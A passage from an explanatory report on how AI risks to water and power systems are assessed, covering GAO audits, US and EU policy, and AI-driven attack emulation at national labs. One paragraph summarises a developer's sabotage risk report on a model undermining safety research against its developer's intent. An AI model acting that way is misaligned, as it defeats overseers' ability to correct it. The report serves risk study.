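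The audit checked only whether the assessments were complete, not whether they were right. An agency that invented a likelihood for every risk could have scored better than one that honestly gave none. GAO's criteria are a reasonable minimum for an assessment meant to guide spending, but meeting all six would not prove that the money went to the right place.

The assessments had one traceable effect. CISA analysed them together, and DHS drew on that analysis for safety guidelines it issued to infrastructure owners and operators in April 2024. The analysis found more than 150 beneficial uses of AI, mostly in work that was already partly automated, and the agencies expected more complex uses later. The guidelines are voluntary, and GAO does not report that any operator changed a protection because of them.

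Utility Dive reports that the Energy Department's cybersecurity office, in its assessment of AI risks to the energy sector, concluded that most of the risks it found "can be mitigated through best practices", protection of important data and models, and in some cases more research. That may well be true, but the conclusion counts risks without weighing them by the harm they could cause. If best practices deal with 19 of 20 risks and the twentieth accounts for 90 percent of the expected harm, most of the expected harm remains. In the department's announcement, *DOE Delivers Initial Risk Assessment on Artificial Intelligence for Critical Energy Infrastructure*, its cybersecurity director called the assessment part of the office's continuing work with the sector, so a later version could have added the weights.

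### What became of the yearly assessments

President Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, days before the second set of assessments was due. That March, a new White House order put several other policies under review, including National Security Memorandum 22, the 2024 document that sets out how federal agencies manage risks to infrastructure. According to GAO, DHS has paused its work under the memorandum and says no sector assessments can go ahead until the review ends.

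GAO's recommendation was therefore still open in July 2026. DHS originally planned to issue the missing guidance by March 31, 2025, and now expects to finish by March 31, 2027. GAO's update doesn't mention a second set of assessments. The 17 assessments GAO audited are older than all seven models in AISI's comparison of hacking ability, so they are a poor guide to what attackers can do now.

The review is part of a broader change. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Achieves Efficiency Through State and Local Preparedness* (2025), a fact sheet on the March order, describes a move from an "all-hazards" approach, which prepares for emergencies of every kind, to one based on ranking risks. The White House's *National Resilience Strategy* (2026), published in June, promises a National Risk Register and revised requirements for risk assessments. It calls for the government to quantify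 risk using realistic assessments rather than "extreme, speculative, or fantastical scenarios". Its references to AI concern building and using the technology, not harm from it.

An official could use that sentence to dismiss any catastrophe involving AI, since none has happened. The same argument would have ruled out the Reactor Safety Study, which began before any commercial reactor of the type it examined had melted down. A pathway map offers a better test of what is fantastical, because officials can check the evidence for each step. There is evidence for the water company's bad update, badly set alarm and shortage of trained staff. There is also evidence for the early steps in Dubber and Lazar's account of a runaway military weapon, but not yet for the last ones.

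The strategy is also more compatible with pathway mapping than that one phrase suggests. It directs industry to "address single points of failure" and aims for fewer and shorter disruptions to communities, and a map helps with both. The risk of abandoning the all-hazards approach is that a register may list dangers one at a time. A protection that helps against many dangers, such as manual controls, could then rank below more specialised protections for each danger, even if it is the best purchase overall.

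In *New CISA directive will reshape how agencies prioritize cyber risks, official says*, DiMolfetta (2026) reports that a CISA directive will require other federal agencies to plan first against the most devastating attacks. This resembles the consequence-driven method and, unlike the sector assessments, leads directly to decisions about what to do first. But the directive applies to federal agencies, which do not own most pumps and power lines.

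The arrangements for protecting critical infrastructure sectors are still changing. The administration eliminated the previous security framework in 2025, angering experts and operators, and DHS proposed a new one in July 2026 (Geller, 2026, *DHS proposes new critical infrastructure security framework*). CISA's strategic plan followed in October. It mentions AI only briefly but promises guidance on dependence on outside suppliers (Geller, 2026, *CISA promises proactive critical infrastructure defense in new strategic plan*). Good guidance on suppliers would help with a faulty AI update even if it never mentioned AI.

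### Rankings before AI

Federal agencies had trouble ranking risks to infrastructure long before AI was a concern. The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) accepted the department's basic formula, which combines threat, vulnerability and consequence and which Cox criticises. But it found that none of the department's methods, except those for natural disasters, was yet good enough to support decisions, because nobody had tested whether they were valid and reliable. Natural disasters have long records and don't react to defences, so the exception gives little reason to expect similar methods to work for AI failures.

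A ranking can also influence funding when few people trust it. CISA kept a national list of priority assets that affected how much preparedness funding states received. In a 2022 audit, GAO reported that nine of the 12 CISA officials and all ten infrastructure stakeholders it interviewed doubted that the list was relevant or useful. Stakeholders said that cyberattacks were among the most common threats they faced and that the list did not reflect this. No more than 14 of the 56 states and territories had sent in updates in any year since fiscal 2017.

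Unlike the AI assessments, this list clearly affected decisions about protection. That influence does little to recommend it, because money allocated from an outdated list goes to the places that mattered when the list was last updated. If the 17 AI assessments had contained a ranking and grants had followed it, the country might now be spending money on the AI risks of January 2024.

### What the law requires of developers

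AI developers now have to assess some of the same pathways, starting with the model instead of the critical system. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers, with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, to publish a framework explaining how they assess and address catastrophic risks. They must summarise the results of these assessments when they release a new frontier model, and regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from using such models inside the company. The law does not prescribe a method, so a developer can comply without drawing a pathway or estimating a probability.

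The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, requires more of developers that choose to sign it. Those with the most capable models can use it to show that they comply with the EU's binding AI Act. Signatories must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks, including those on critical infrastructure; and harmful manipulation. For each risk, the developer writes scenarios, models how the harm could come about, and estimates its probability and severity in words or numbers. It must then decide whether the risk is acceptable before putting the model on the market.

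The American sector assessments lacked that final decision. If a developer finds the risk unacceptable, it has to add safeguards or hold the model back, so the analysis leads to action. But that action applies only to the model. A developer might make its model refuse to help attack a power station, but it has no say in whether the station has working manual controls.

Developers' published reports tend not to trace harm into specific infrastructure. Anthropic's first sabotage risk report, published in October 2025, considers how Claude Opus 4 might act against its developer's intentions and rates the risk of a significant contribution to later catastrophe as "very low, but not completely negligible". The report concentrates on what the model could do inside an AI company, such as undermining safety research, and does not follow the harm into a particular water or power system. Outside reviewers,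 rather than Google DeepMind, raised the routes through infrastructure and finance when they reviewed its safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A grid company could use reports like these to help estimate how often a model will misbehave, but it would have to work out for itself how that misbehavior could lead to a failure on its grid.

The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems do not yet apply. The Act classes an AI system as high-risk if it is a safety component in managing road traffic or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. Providers of such systems will have to identify the foreseeable risks, estimate them and adopt measures to address them, which closely matches the last four of GAO's six activities. These duties were due to begin on August 2, 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment, which took effect six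 days earlier, postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028. Until then, a European utility that wants such an analysis from its supplier has to ask for it in the contract.

### Using AI to find the weak points

Government laboratories have begun to use AI for some of the slow, repetitive work of mapping. Energy Department officials say that AI is helping them find weaknesses in the grid and model how critical systems depend on one another, according to Federal News Network's *Energy Department leans on AI to harden the grid, military installations* (November 2026). Modelling these dependencies could be the more valuable use, because no single company can see all the dependencies around it, such as a fuel lorry it shares with a hospital.

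Such a model still needs checking against the real world, since a dependency that exists only in the model could lead engineers to give a real one lower priority. One way to judge the work would be to record which line or substation the engineers would protect first, both before and after they see the model's results. If their choices never changed, the results would have confirmed what they already knew.

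Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), an Energy Department research centre, has tested an AI agent for *adversary emulation*, which means re-creating a known attack to find out whether a defence would stop it. According to PNNL's *Generative AI Speeds up Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026), defenders usually receive only a written description of an attack, and rebuilding a complicated one can take weeks and cost tens of thousands of dollars. PNNL's agent, ALOHA, uses Anthropic's Claude to rebuild the attack from a plain-English description, then runs it against a copy of the target with no outside connection. The defenders improve their protections, and ALOHA tries again.

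The researchers tested ALOHA on a simulated water treatment plant that PNNL operates for CISA, using an attack with more than 100 steps. PNNL says that defending against it took three hours. Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* specifies that the three hours were spent reconstructing the attack, and cites PNNL's estimate that this would otherwise have taken several weeks. The test, in summer 2025, used Claude Sonnet 4. Newer models have since surpassed it, so the same work may be faster now.

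If rebuilding one attack takes three weeks, a team can test about 17 in a year. If it takes three hours, the team could rebuild the same 17 in 51 hours. The bottleneck would then move from finding out which barriers fail to replacing them, because somebody still has to design the new protection, buy it, and install it at a plant that can't stop supplying water.

ALOHA tests barriers on a pathway that somebody has already described. A water company can use it to check whether a separation between two networks would have stopped last month's attack on another utility. It would not reveal the risk from the Friday update, which involved no attack, or from the absence of the two employees who knew how to run the pumps. Both organisations present the trial as a demonstration, and neither reports that a working plant changed a protection because of it.

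Cheaper reconstruction could also make companies more willing to share what they learn about attacks. PNNL points out that a company that has paid a lot to rebuild an attack has little incentive to share the details with other possible targets. If rebuilding costs almost nothing, the company loses less by sharing. But attackers can use similar tools, and Anthropic acknowledges that better models may help both sides.

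A related project is closer to daily operations. The Department of Energy's *CESER and Sandia National Lab are Using AI* (2026) describes a system, developed with Sandia National Laboratories, that uses language models and is meant to let utility operators detect cyber threats and locate their source. The system belongs to the AI-FORTS programme, which the Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence For Operationally Resilient Technologies and Systems* describes as a way to drive innovation in AI for energy security. Detection is itself a protective barrier, and most industrial networks lack it, so utilities that installed the system would gain protection even if they had never mapped their pathways to failure.

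### Who can afford to act

An attack reconstruction that costs $50,000 comes to 2.5 cents per person for a utility that serves two million people, but $1.25 per person for the water company's town of 40,000. Smaller operators have therefore relied on free help, and some of that help is ending. Geller (2026), in *CISA scraps 6 free cybersecurity assessments for critical infrastructure operators*, reports that CISA's regional staff will stop performing six kinds of assessment, including its Cyber Resilience Reviews, because of concerns about workload. Geller also quotes Tatyana Bolton, who leads an industry group called the OT Cyber Coalition and blamed "severe budget cuts".

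A few months earlier, a presidential order had told CISA to work with other agencies to help infrastructure operators get cyber defence tools, including frontier AI models. IANS Research's *CISA Moving Quickly to Implement New AI Executive Order* (2026) warns that this could be difficult for an agency already short of money and capacity. AI tools may replace part of what the free assessments provided. Axios' *National labs are quietly making breakthroughs in AI-powered cyber defense* (2026) reports that ALOHA makes attack simulations more accessible to organisations that lack the budget or expert staff for traditional ones.

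But operators also need staff time to fix the weaknesses they find. Suppose an AI tool gives two utilities the same list of 60 weaknesses, each of which takes one engineer two days to fix. A city utility with ten engineers could finish in 12 working days. A small utility with one engineer would need 120, or about half a year, and would have to leave other work undone. The order of fixes matters little for the city utility, but the small one could remain exposed to the worst weakness for months if it fixes that one late. Operators with few staff would therefore gain the most from a ranking of weaknesses, but they are often the least able to produce one.

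Even a large company with an accurate ranking may decide not to act on it. The Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026) notes that much critical infrastructure is privately owned, while the risks to it are often a shared public concern. In the grid company's calculation, keeping intruders out cost $5 million and saved the region $10 million over 20 years. If the company would bear only 5 percent of the losses from an outage, it would save only $500,000 and have no financial reason to spend the $5 million. Better analysis wouldn't change that, so a regulator would have to require the protection, let the company recover the cost from customers, or pay for part of it.

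The National Resilience Strategy, by contrast, gives more responsibility to states, local governments and industry, and reserves federal help for disruptions they can't handle themselves. Local staff know their own alarms and valves better than federal officials do, but they can't easily find out that 300 other towns use the same forecasting system. No single town has much reason to pay for an analysis that would benefit all the others.

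The supplier of that system knows how its model fails, which conditions it has never tested and how many customers will receive the next update, so it could draw the first half of the pathway once and give it to every customer. Each water company would then only have to add its own half, starting with where its low-level alarm is set and who can run the pumps by hand on a weekend.
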